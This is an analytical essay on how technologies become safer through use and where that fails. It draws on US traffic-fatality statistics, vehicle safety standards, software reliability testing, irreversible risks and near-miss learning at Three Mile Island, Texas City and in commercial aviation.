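The National Safety Council puts the death rate at 18.65 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1923, about 5.5 in 1967 and 1.30 in 2024. For the first half of 2026, the council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12. Total deaths peaked much later than the rate, at 54,589 in 1972 by the federal count.

The council counts anyone who dies within a year of a crash, on or off public roads, while NHTSA counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. For 2024, the council counted 42,789 deaths and NHTSA counted 39,254, a rate of 1.19. NHTSA's rate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Comparing the council's figure for 2024 with NHTSA's for 2026 would give a fall of 22 percent in about two years. The council's own comparison, between the first halves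 of 2024 and 2026, gives 10 percent.

The table below uses only federal figures. The last column shows the steady yearly fall that would take the rate from its starting value to its final one.

| Period | Rate at start | Rate at end | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–67 | 21.03 | 5.26 | 3.1% |
| 1957–67 | 5.71 | 5.26 | 0.8% |
| 1967–87 | 5.26 | 2.41 | 3.8% |
| 1987–2024 | 2.41 | 1.19 | 1.9% |
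| 1967–2024 | 5.26 | 1.19 | 2.6% |

(The early figures are rough. The council's rate for 1923 is lower than the federal one, although its definition is broader, and would make the first yearly fall 2.7 percent.)

Correct arithmetic can support either side of the argument over regulation, depending on which years are compared. Supporters can point out that progress was more than four times as fast in the two decades after the standards as in the decade before them, and opponents that it was slower in all the years since 1967 than in all the years before.

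The same choice determines how many lives the laws appear to have saved. If the rate had kept falling at its 1923–67 pace, it would have reached about 1.2 by 2014, and about 3,500 more people would have died that year. At the 1957–67 pace, it would have been about 3.6, and about 75,000 more people would have died. The Center for Auto Safety credits the 1966 laws with saving 3.5 million lives over fifty years because it assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed at its 1966 level. That assumption is hard to defend because the rate had already fallen by about three quarters.

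The decade before the law was also unusual. The death rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, partly because the large generation born after the Second World War was reaching driving age. These drivers would have become safer as they grew older, with or without the law. In 1974 the rate fell by 14 percent during an oil crisis that brought high fuel prices and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. We therefore can't tell from the total death rate how much the vehicle standards achieved.

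### Lives saved, device by device

A more direct method is to estimate how often each device saves someone in a crash. NHTSA's researchers compared cars of the same model built just before and just after it received a new device, and controlled statistically for other differences. Kahane combined the results in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*.

Kahane gives the example of 1,000 drivers killed in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Collapsible steering columns reduce such deaths by 12.1 percent, leaving 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts prevent 42 percent of those, leaving 510. Air bags prevent 25.3 percent of the remaining deaths, leaving 381. Together, the three devices save 619 of the 1,000 drivers. Kahane's model works backwards from the people who actually died in modern cars to estimate how many more would have died without each device.

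The total for 1960 to 2012 is 613,501 lives.

| Device | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 |
| Collapsible steering assemblies | 79,989 |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 |
| All others | 78,160 |

The devices saved only an estimated 509 people in 1967, before the standards. The largest gain came almost two decades later, when states began to require people to wear the belts already in their cars, and the estimate rose from 4,835 lives saved in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. Reformers were right that engineers could make crashes survivable, but their most effective device, the seat belt, still required drivers to change their behavior.

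Kahane's figures also allow a rough division of the credit. Between 1960 and 2012, deaths per vehicle-mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by about 81 percent. His model implies that without the devices they would still have fallen by about 58 percent, because of better roads and medical care, fewer drunk drivers and other changes. The devices more than halved the remaining death rate. On this estimate, the devices and the other changes contributed about equally, so the older safety movement was wrong mainly because it left out the devices.

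Carmakers would have installed some of the devices without a law. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the benefits from 1968 to 2019 to the federal standards and 37 percent to voluntary installation. It values the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths, but that total appears to include deaths prevented by voluntary installation.

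Buyers also came to care about safety once they could compare cars. The government began publishing crash ratings in the late 1970s, and the IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, started its own tests in 1995 to push manufacturers beyond the federal standards. In 2009 the IIHS crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. The Bel Air's driver would have died, while the Malibu's driver would probably have had only a minor leg injury.

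### Did drivers cancel the benefit?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had not reduced deaths overall. In his theory, drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so when a device makes crashes less deadly, they drive faster and crash more often. Economists call this risk compensation. Mine owners did something similar when they used the Davy lamp to reach gassier coal.

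Peltzman modelled road deaths from 1947 to 1965 using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, then used the model to predict deaths up to 1972. The actual total was about what the model predicted, but fewer people died inside cars than he expected and more died outside them. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a study for a Washington think tank, he described the evidence more cautiously as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

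Kahane's estimates don't refute this, because they mostly measure who survives a crash and assume that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. If belts and padding made drivers reckless, the extra crashes would not reduce his total.

Other researchers tested the theory directly. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies that had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants, and objected to Peltzman's reliance on general trends in published data. The dispute was still unsettled in 1984, when Graham and Garber wrote in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers thought the standards had failed. A year later Garbacz, in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found that the standards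 had reduced deaths substantially, with little or no sign of riskier driving.

Peltzman's test also came too early to show much. Kahane estimates that safety devices saved 2,226 people in 1972, about 4 percent of those who would otherwise have died on the roads. Most drivers didn't wear belts, and many cars were built before the standards. A model that predicts national deaths from income and alcohol could easily be wrong by 4 percent.

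The later effect is so large that full compensation is very unlikely. If a device prevents a fraction *e* of deaths in crashes, drivers cancel its benefit only if their potentially fatal crashes per mile increase by a fraction *e*/(1 − *e*). For *e* = 0.04, that is an increase of about 4 percent, which is quite possible. By 2012, *e* for all devices together was 0.56, so drivers would have needed about 2.3 times as many of these crashes per mile to cancel the benefit.

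Pedestrian deaths are a further check on whether seat belts make drivers more reckless, since belts don't protect pedestrians but reckless driving endangers them. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) shows that pedestrian deaths fell from 7,025 in 1984 to 5,549 in 1992, when belt use rose quickly, although Americans drove 30 percent more. People may also have been walking less, so the decline doesn't prove that belts had no such effect. Some drivers probably do take more risks in some cars, particularly when they can feel the difference, as with better brakes. There is much less reason to expect drivers to speed because of a steering column they have never thought about.

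Pedestrian deaths rose from 4,109 in 2009 to 7,593 in 2022. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations include larger vehicles and phones. Most of the standards protect people inside the car, so a falling death rate for occupants is weak evidence about the danger to everyone else.

### Countries that improved faster

The United States was once among the safest countries in which to drive, but it has since fallen behind. *US falls behind other nations in reducing traffic fatalities and injuries* (2010) reports that between 1995 and 2009, traffic deaths fell by 52 percent in France, 38 percent in Britain, and 50 percent across fifteen high-income countries, compared with 19 percent in the United States. Part of the gap comes from a 23 percent increase in American driving, but the Transportation Research Board found that deaths per kilometer driven also fell faster in nearly every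 other high-income country. NHTSA acknowledges that the American death rate is still high compared with many similar countries.

One explanation is that American officials ignored the car for too long and then paid too little attention to the driver. The Australian state of Victoria required people to wear seat belts in 1970, and most rich countries soon followed. New York became the first American state to require them at the end of 1984. Given how many lives belts saved once Americans wore them, the delay probably led to tens of thousands of deaths. Other researchers reply that the federal government also increased its grants for programs aimed at drivers in those years, and that countries differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. The timing of belt laws is still the clearest difference, and American cars already had belts.

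Countries that took up cars later also had many road deaths as driving spread. The National Academies report that road deaths per person rose by 79 percent in India between 1980 and 1998, though engineers elsewhere had known for decades how to prevent many of them. Much of the rise came from more traffic, but Indian governments and car makers could have adopted more of the known safety measures as traffic grew.

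### The price of a century of improvement

About 4 million people had died on American roads by the end of 2024. The death rate per mile had fallen by more than 90 percent since 1923, yet more than half of the deaths came after the 1966 Act.

Some of these deaths came from risks that people accepted because they valued cars. Others happened because people looked for the cause in the wrong place. DeHaven and Stapp had established the main facts about the second collision by the mid-1950s. If federal standards had started in 1958 and saved lives at the same pace as they did from 1968, they would have saved about 20,000 people in their first ten years, and more later. That estimate is rough, since there was less traffic in the 1950s, but it includes only deaths that resulted from the delay in identifying the cause.

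It seems fair to call the automobile a success for learning from deployment in the narrow sense that use, research and law eventually made each mile much safer. But deployment was a poor way to learn, because carmakers and officials could have learned much of the same from sled tests, crash tests and a few thousand carefully recorded accidents, without waiting for a million and a half deaths.

Cars were also unusually easy to learn from. Americans drove so much that tens of thousands of deaths a year gave researchers enough cases to measure the effect of a single safety device. A small test fleet could not have supplied that evidence, since Americans drove about 84 million miles for each death even in 2024 (testing self-driving cars presents the same difficulty). The deaths also happened in separate crashes, so the country could keep driving while it recorded them and redesigned its cars.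 This was true even in 1972, the year with the most deaths, when about one American in 3,800 died on the roads.

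## When one failure would be final: statistics and irreversibility

The argument for learning from deployment holds only if people can still correct the technology after every failure, as they could after even the worst car crashes. The accident histories barely test this premise, so most of the evidence has to come from statistics and simple models.

### Final for whom

A fatal accident is irreversible for the people it kills. It can also be irreversible for a company or a technology, as when the Texas leptophos plant stopped production after the pesticide had damaged its workers' nerves. Society then loses the product's benefits, but farmers can use something else, and chemists still know what went wrong. An irrecoverable failure leaves society unable to correct the technology or undo the harm. The most extreme cases would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically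 limit its potential. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calls these existential risks, and Bostrom has argued that trial and error cannot work against them. A small society can also suffer an irrecoverable failure, as the three imaginary island settlements did when their stoves burned them down.

All four histories include much harm that was irreversible for its victims, but no irrecoverable failure. Whether a failure is irrecoverable does not depend on the number of deaths. Even after Courrières, French mine owners could study coal dust and change their methods.

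### What a clean record proves

Counting irrecoverable failures cannot show that they are becoming rarer, because the count stays at zero until the first one happens, and by then it is too late. Supporters of a technology can only offer a record of use without such a failure, and a longer record is stronger evidence.

Suppose each use has the same small chance *p* of failure, and the uses are independent. The chance that *n* uses in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

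(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* uses with no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 3/*n*, which would also depend on what people knew beforehand. It means that any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty.)

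Showing that a technology fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure. One million is too few, because a technology that fails once per million uses on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through its first million without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, 1.09 people died in American traffic for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, some 200 times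 the rate for human drivers.

Even self-driving cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. They would have a 78 percent chance of at least one death over that distance, and the testers would then have to drive much farther. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

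One objection raised in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, was that the test need not stop at 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to deployment, and about 96 people would die during the study. A country might well accept this for cars, since about 90 people died on American roads on an average day in 2013, but it could not run the same study on a failure that can only happen once.

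Exposure to an irrecoverable failure is often best measured in years of use by a whole society, and the records are short. Fifty years without a failure give an upper bound of about 6 percent on the yearly chance of one. A technology with a 1 percent chance of irrecoverable failure each year would go fifty years without one about 60 percent of the time.

The rule also assumes the uses are independent. If a million copies of the same program receive the same unusual input on the same day, those uses are closer to one trial than to a million.

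### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem in the software that controls aircraft. The usual target for a civil airliner was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this was reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a single critical system would have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

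They then calculated what testing can prove. Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate, and sees the program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

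Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years, and one failure is not enough for a good estimate.

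Butler and Finelli projected from an earlier experiment's data that fixing each bug as it appeared would take too long to reach the target. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

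Testing can work when a system receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure shrinks to 16 days. Testing at that speed does not help with a flight control system, which already receives ten or more inputs a second.

Other evidence helps less than one might expect. Suppose a developer has met the target on all of its last *n* projects. With no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate, the chance that the next project will also meet the target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes in a row the chance of failure is still one in twelve. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may differ from the system in use. If someone is already very confident in a program before testing it, their confidence afterward comes mostly from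 that prior belief rather than from the test.

Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants as one solution. Under it, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. They therefore had to provide separate safety mechanisms, so that no plant depended on a program being more reliable than anyone could demonstrate.

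### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini (2025) pointed out when he defended Kalra and Paddock's method in the email discussion. Learning from deployment breaks this assumption because its purpose is to change the system.

A fix usually removes one fault, but it can introduce another of any severity. The only way to be sure from experience alone that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time, so some of the failure-free operation has to be repeated. Small changes to well-understood parts weaken the earlier evidence less than large ones. But Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

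A new environment weakens the record in the same way. An operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to predict the difference. Coal miners had used the Davy lamp safely for years in still air, but that did not show how it would behave in the strong current from a ventilating fan. AI systems have both problems when developers change them between releases and people then put them to new uses.

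### How fast the danger must fall

A failure rate that keeps falling does not guarantee safety in the long run. Let *h*(*x*) be the hazard, meaning the chance of an irrecoverable failure per unit of exposure, after exposure *x*. The chance of avoiding such a failure over a short further exposure d*x* is 1 − *h*(*x*) d*x*. Multiplying these chances gives exp(−*H*), the chance of having had no irrecoverable failure so far, where *H* is the cumulative hazard, the sum of *h*(*x*) d*x* over all exposure so far.

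*H* is also the expected number of failures if failures can repeat. Boilers on the western rivers became much safer between 1825 and 1852, but there were 241 explosions in that period. If the first explosion had been final for society, none of that improvement would have followed.

A simple formula shows how much the speed of improvement matters:

*h*(*x*) = *h*₀(1 + *x*/*k*)^(−*b*)

Here *h*₀ is the hazard at the start, *k* is the amount of exposure it takes for improvement to get going, and *b* controls how quickly the hazard falls after that. Adding up the hazard gives, for any *b* except 1,

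*H*(*x*) = [*h*₀*k*/(*b* − 1)] × [1 − (1 + *x*/*k*)^(1−*b*)]

If *b* is greater than 1, *H* never exceeds *h*₀*k*/(*b* − 1), so society has some chance of never suffering the failure. If *b* is 1 or less, *H* grows without limit and the failure is certain to happen eventually, even though the hazard keeps falling towards zero.

The table uses a starting hazard of 1 percent a year and a *k* of 10 years, with the same amount of use every year.

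| *b* | Yearly hazard after 100 years | No failure in 100 years | No failure in 1,000 years | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement) | 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.30% | 63% | 16% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.008% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

With *b* at 0.5, a society has a 37 percent chance of a failure within a century. If it survives, people looking back would see that the hazard had fallen by 70 percent, and might reasonably call this a success. With *b* at 1, a failure is certain to happen eventually, but this is less alarming than it sounds because the chance of having had no failure doesn't drop to one half for about 10,000 years.

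These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured *b* for an irrecoverable failure. Ordinary software gives a rough idea of what *b* can be. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. The failure rate therefore fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of running time, so *b* was about 0.5.

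This is one program, but they consistently found diminishing returns of this kind. Returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A hazard that falls by a constant percentage every year does better than one with a *b* of 0.5. Its total over all future years is roughly the starting hazard divided by the yearly rate of decline. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and falls by 2.6 percent a year, the pace at which the American road death rate fell from 1967 to 2024, the chance of never having the failure is about 68 percent. If it falls by 6.5 percent a year, the pace at which boiler explosions per person-mile fell before 1852, the chance is about 86 percent.

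However, those historical rates are per mile. Traffic was growing, so hazard would have built up faster than these percentages suggest.

The model also assumes that the hazard falls before the irrecoverable failure has ever happened, so the learning must come from something else, such as smaller failures, tests or research. The command and control program improved because it failed 130 times, and steamboats improved partly because hundreds of them blew up. Applying their pace of improvement to a failure that can happen only once probably overestimates how fast the hazard would fall, unless smaller failures have much the same causes.

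With *b* at 2, half of the total hazard falls in the first ten years, when people have learned least. Halving the starting hazard before release would halve *H* in every row of the table.

### What survivors can infer

Only societies that have survived can study their own records, and Ćirković and colleagues, who mostly discuss natural disasters, argue that this makes the records misleading. Suppose a gigantic volcanic eruption had a 50 percent chance of happening during human evolution, and our ancestors would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 200 such worlds, people would exist in all of the 100 that had no eruption, but in only 10 of the 100 that had one. An eruption would therefore appear in the past of only 10 of the 110 inhabited worlds, or 9 percent. Observers who took that figure as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

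The deadlier a disaster is, the less accurately we can estimate its probability from the past. If an event would certainly have killed everyone, no observer could find one in their past, however probable it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on such a past deserve no confidence, and they recommend looking for other evidence. For example, astronomers can compare craters on Earth with those elsewhere in the solar system.

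Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people start out thinking that a technology's yearly chance of ending their society is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. At 10 percent, about one society in 200 would last fifty years, while at 0.1 percent about 95 in 100 would. People whose society has lasted fifty years should therefore think the lower figure about 185 times as likely as the higher one.

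Thomas accepts that survivors tend to have had unusually few disasters, which would suggest that the true rate is higher than in their records. But their survival also makes a low rate more likely, and he shows that the two effects cancel. He compares this to a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, while his dog, which sometimes barks at heads, stays silent. The silence would be evidence that few heads came up, but the man has already counted them, so he learns nothing more about the coin from it. In the same way, once people have counted the eruptions in their past, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence of how often eruptions happen.

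Thomas's reply seems right for a society judging its own record, although philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and he expects that step to be controversial. It doesn't remove every selection problem. In another of his examples, a researcher picks ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose only people who were still alive. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and they had all reached 100, it would be good evidence.

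The visitor who collected records only from inhabited islands made the first researcher's mistake.

Even an unbiased record can be too short. Fifty years without a failure are good evidence against a yearly hazard of 10 percent, but they are only about 1.6 times as likely under a hazard of 0.1 percent as under one of 1 percent. Telling those two apart requires looking at how the technology works.

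### Waiting, and what it costs

When a decision is irreversible and people may soon know more, waiting has a value of its own, which economists now call quasi-option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about developing natural land. As the OECD explains, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

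*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the argument in a two-period model. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. A dam built now brings a benefit of 10 in the first decade. After that, it has a 70 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −60, because the valley it destroyed turns out to be valuable. Building now is worth 10 + 70 − 18 = 62 on average. A planner who assumes nobody will know more in ten years values waiting at 70 − 18 = 52, and so builds now.

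If the answer will be known by then, however, the government can wait and build only if the news is good. This makes waiting worth 70, which is 8 more than building. The quasi-option value is the 18 that learning the answer adds to the value of waiting.

Arrow and Fisher argued that flexibility should count as a benefit, but they did not conclude that irreversible actions are always wrong. If the dam's benefit in the first decade were 25, building now would be worth 77, and the government should build it. An irrecoverable failure makes the possible loss much larger, so the benefit of acting now must also be much larger, unless the failure is extremely unlikely.

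The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. But they think environmental questions usually depend on research that scientists can do without developing anything, such as studying the medicinal properties of plants.

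The Franklin Institute's boiler experiments were research of this kind, but some faults in the factory machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied could only be found through use. Even then, it matters how much use is necessary. If a few exploratory wells can settle a question, the need to answer it doesn't justify building a whole oil field.

The hazard model shows the same difference. Suppose *b* is 2 and the total hazard is 0.1. If the technology becomes safer only through use, waiting ten years postpones that hazard without reducing it. If ten years of research would halve the starting hazard, waiting cuts the total to 0.05 and the chance of ever having the failure from about 9.5 to 4.9 percent.

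Delay can also do harm, as Wildavsky insisted, and some of that harm is as irreversible for its victims as an accident. Kalra and Paddock put American road deaths at about 32,000 a year. If self-driving cars would prevent a tenth of those, each year of delay would mean about 3,200 more deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove such cars safe before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever developers did. They therefore called for rules that regulators could adapt as the technology changed. Precautions can also commit money permanently, because a policy's costs may be irreversible too, as the OECD notes.

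Delay could even be irrecoverable for society, if the new technology would have prevented some other catastrophe. Suppose it would remove a separate danger of 0.1 percent a year. Waiting ten years for the research would then add about 0.01 to the total hazard and subtract 0.05, so waiting would still be much safer. If the separate danger were 1 percent a year, waiting would add 0.1 and make the irrecoverable outcome more likely. Waiting and deploying now are equally dangerous when the separate danger is about 0.5 percent a year.

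## Learning before the severe failure: near misses, testing and caution

Smaller failures can help people prevent an irrecoverable one only if the lessons learned from them also apply to it. That was not the case at Courrières, where French mining engineers had learned little about coal dust from their success against gas. Other industries have done better, and much depends on whether the small failures and the severe one share causes.

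### When a small failure is informative

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. A precursor is a smaller failure that shares part of its causal path with a severe one. The two overlap. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as a sequence of events that needed only one more to become an accident, which makes it a particularly serious precursor.

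Precursors let engineers estimate the rate of severe failures before the first one happens, when a clean record proves little. The expected number of severe failures a year equals the number of precursors a year multiplied by the chance that a precursor develops into a severe failure. Suppose a certain valve sticks open five times a year across an industry, and this becomes a severe failure if operators misread the situation and an automatic backup also fails. If operators misread it one time in 50, the backup fails one time in 20, and the two are independent, the industry should expect 5 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.005 severe failures a year, or one every 200 years.

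The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the operators and the backup rely on the same faulty gauge, the backup might fail in half the cases where the operators are misled, and the industry should expect a severe failure every 20 years. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) points out that records of precursors can expose a mistaken assumption of independence, because the two faults will occur together more often than the calculation predicts. But the records don't help with a severe failure whose causes have never produced a smaller one.

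Companies also have to decide which events to collect. If they ask only for serious events, they may miss a danger that nobody expected, but if they ask for everything, false alarms can overwhelm the people who read the reports. Some near misses leave no record. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay two meters from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car's data will show that it kept its distance.

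### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. Derivan, who wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, was the shift supervisor that day. The event began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

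| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Operators' mistake | Interfered with emergency pumps | Cut emergency pumps by over 90 percent |
| Reactor power | 9 percent | Nearly full |
| Time the leak lasted | About 20 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| Result | No serious consequences | Severe damage to the reactor core |

The two events followed almost the same causal path. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, wrote more than a year before the accident that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, raised similar concerns. Babcock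 & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

A 1974 federal study estimated reactor risks and found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could do the same damage. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected by the time it happened, because American plants had already operated for over 400 reactor-years.

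Operators could have learned nearly everything they needed to know from a harmless event, but the lesson didn't reach them. A written prediction from the reactor's own manufacturer is hard to dismiss as hindsight, even though warnings look clearer after an accident than before it, when they compete with many others that lead nowhere. After the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such experience, and the NRC began to estimate how close each precursor had come to damaging a core.

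### Texas City

In 1931 the insurance investigator H. W. Heinrich estimated that for each major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would also reduce large ones. That is true only if small and large accidents have the same causes.

On March 23, 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 (Insurance Journal, 2012). Operators starting up a processing unit had overfilled a tall tower. About 15 minutes before the explosion, the liquid had reached 158 feet while the control system indicated 7.9 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation. Flammable liquid overflowed into the relief system and escaped from a stack near the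 trailers.

BP had judged safety by individual injuries, which mostly came from things like slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Preventing these doesn't fix equipment faults such as a faulty level gauge. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* says OSHA had carried out only one planned inspection of the refinery's process safety, in 1998.

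The Chemical Safety Board's report lists better precursors, namely earlier releases from the same relief system and earlier problems with the same tower during startup. Five years later, BP and its contractor Transocean praised the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig for its low injury rate. The rig exploded later that day, killing 11 people.

Two disasters are too few to show how often low injury rates are misleading. A study by Wolf, which Cooke (2003) describes in *Learning from Incidents*, gives somewhat broader evidence. Among 36 refineries, the more complex ones tended to spill hazardous materials more often, but their injury rates were not significantly higher. The two measures were still somewhat related, since complex refineries with many spills did have more injuries. Some refineries also reported no spills and gave no injury figures, possibly only because they kept poor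 records.

### How commercial aviation learns

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

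In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, arranged for the space agency NASA to run a confidential reporting system. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the FAA, so it can criticize the FAA. The board only makes recommendations, and courts cannot use its findings on probable cause in lawsuits for damages. These limits reduce the incentive to hide information, which McChord had noticed on the railroads.

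Airlines also learn from flights on which nothing went wrong. Higgins explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that analysts use data recorded on every flight to find problems such as runways where planes are starting to arrive too fast or badly aligned. Since 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies have shared such information through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and the airlines have agreed not to compete on safety.

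Much of a passenger plane's testing happens during certification, before it carries passengers, so less has to be learned from crashes. The manufacturer has to show that the wings can carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and that everyone can leave the plane within 90 seconds using half the exits.

Airline accidents have become much rarer. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reprints accident rates for eleven large American airlines from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. The median airline had 13.2 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, including those in which nobody died, 9.0 in 1966–70 and 3.6 in 1981–86. By around 2000, a fatal accident happened about once in three million flights. Higgins puts a passenger's more recent risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million, but this is not directly comparable with the rate of fatal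 accidents, because many passengers survive them.

Regulation contributed to this, but nobody can say how much, because the same basic rules applied to all the airlines, leaving no unregulated group for comparison. Some rules had visible results. After the 1974 crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and such crashes became much rarer. Better engines, radar and simulators also arrived in those decades. Rules were not the whole explanation, since airlines under the same regulator had very different accident rates.

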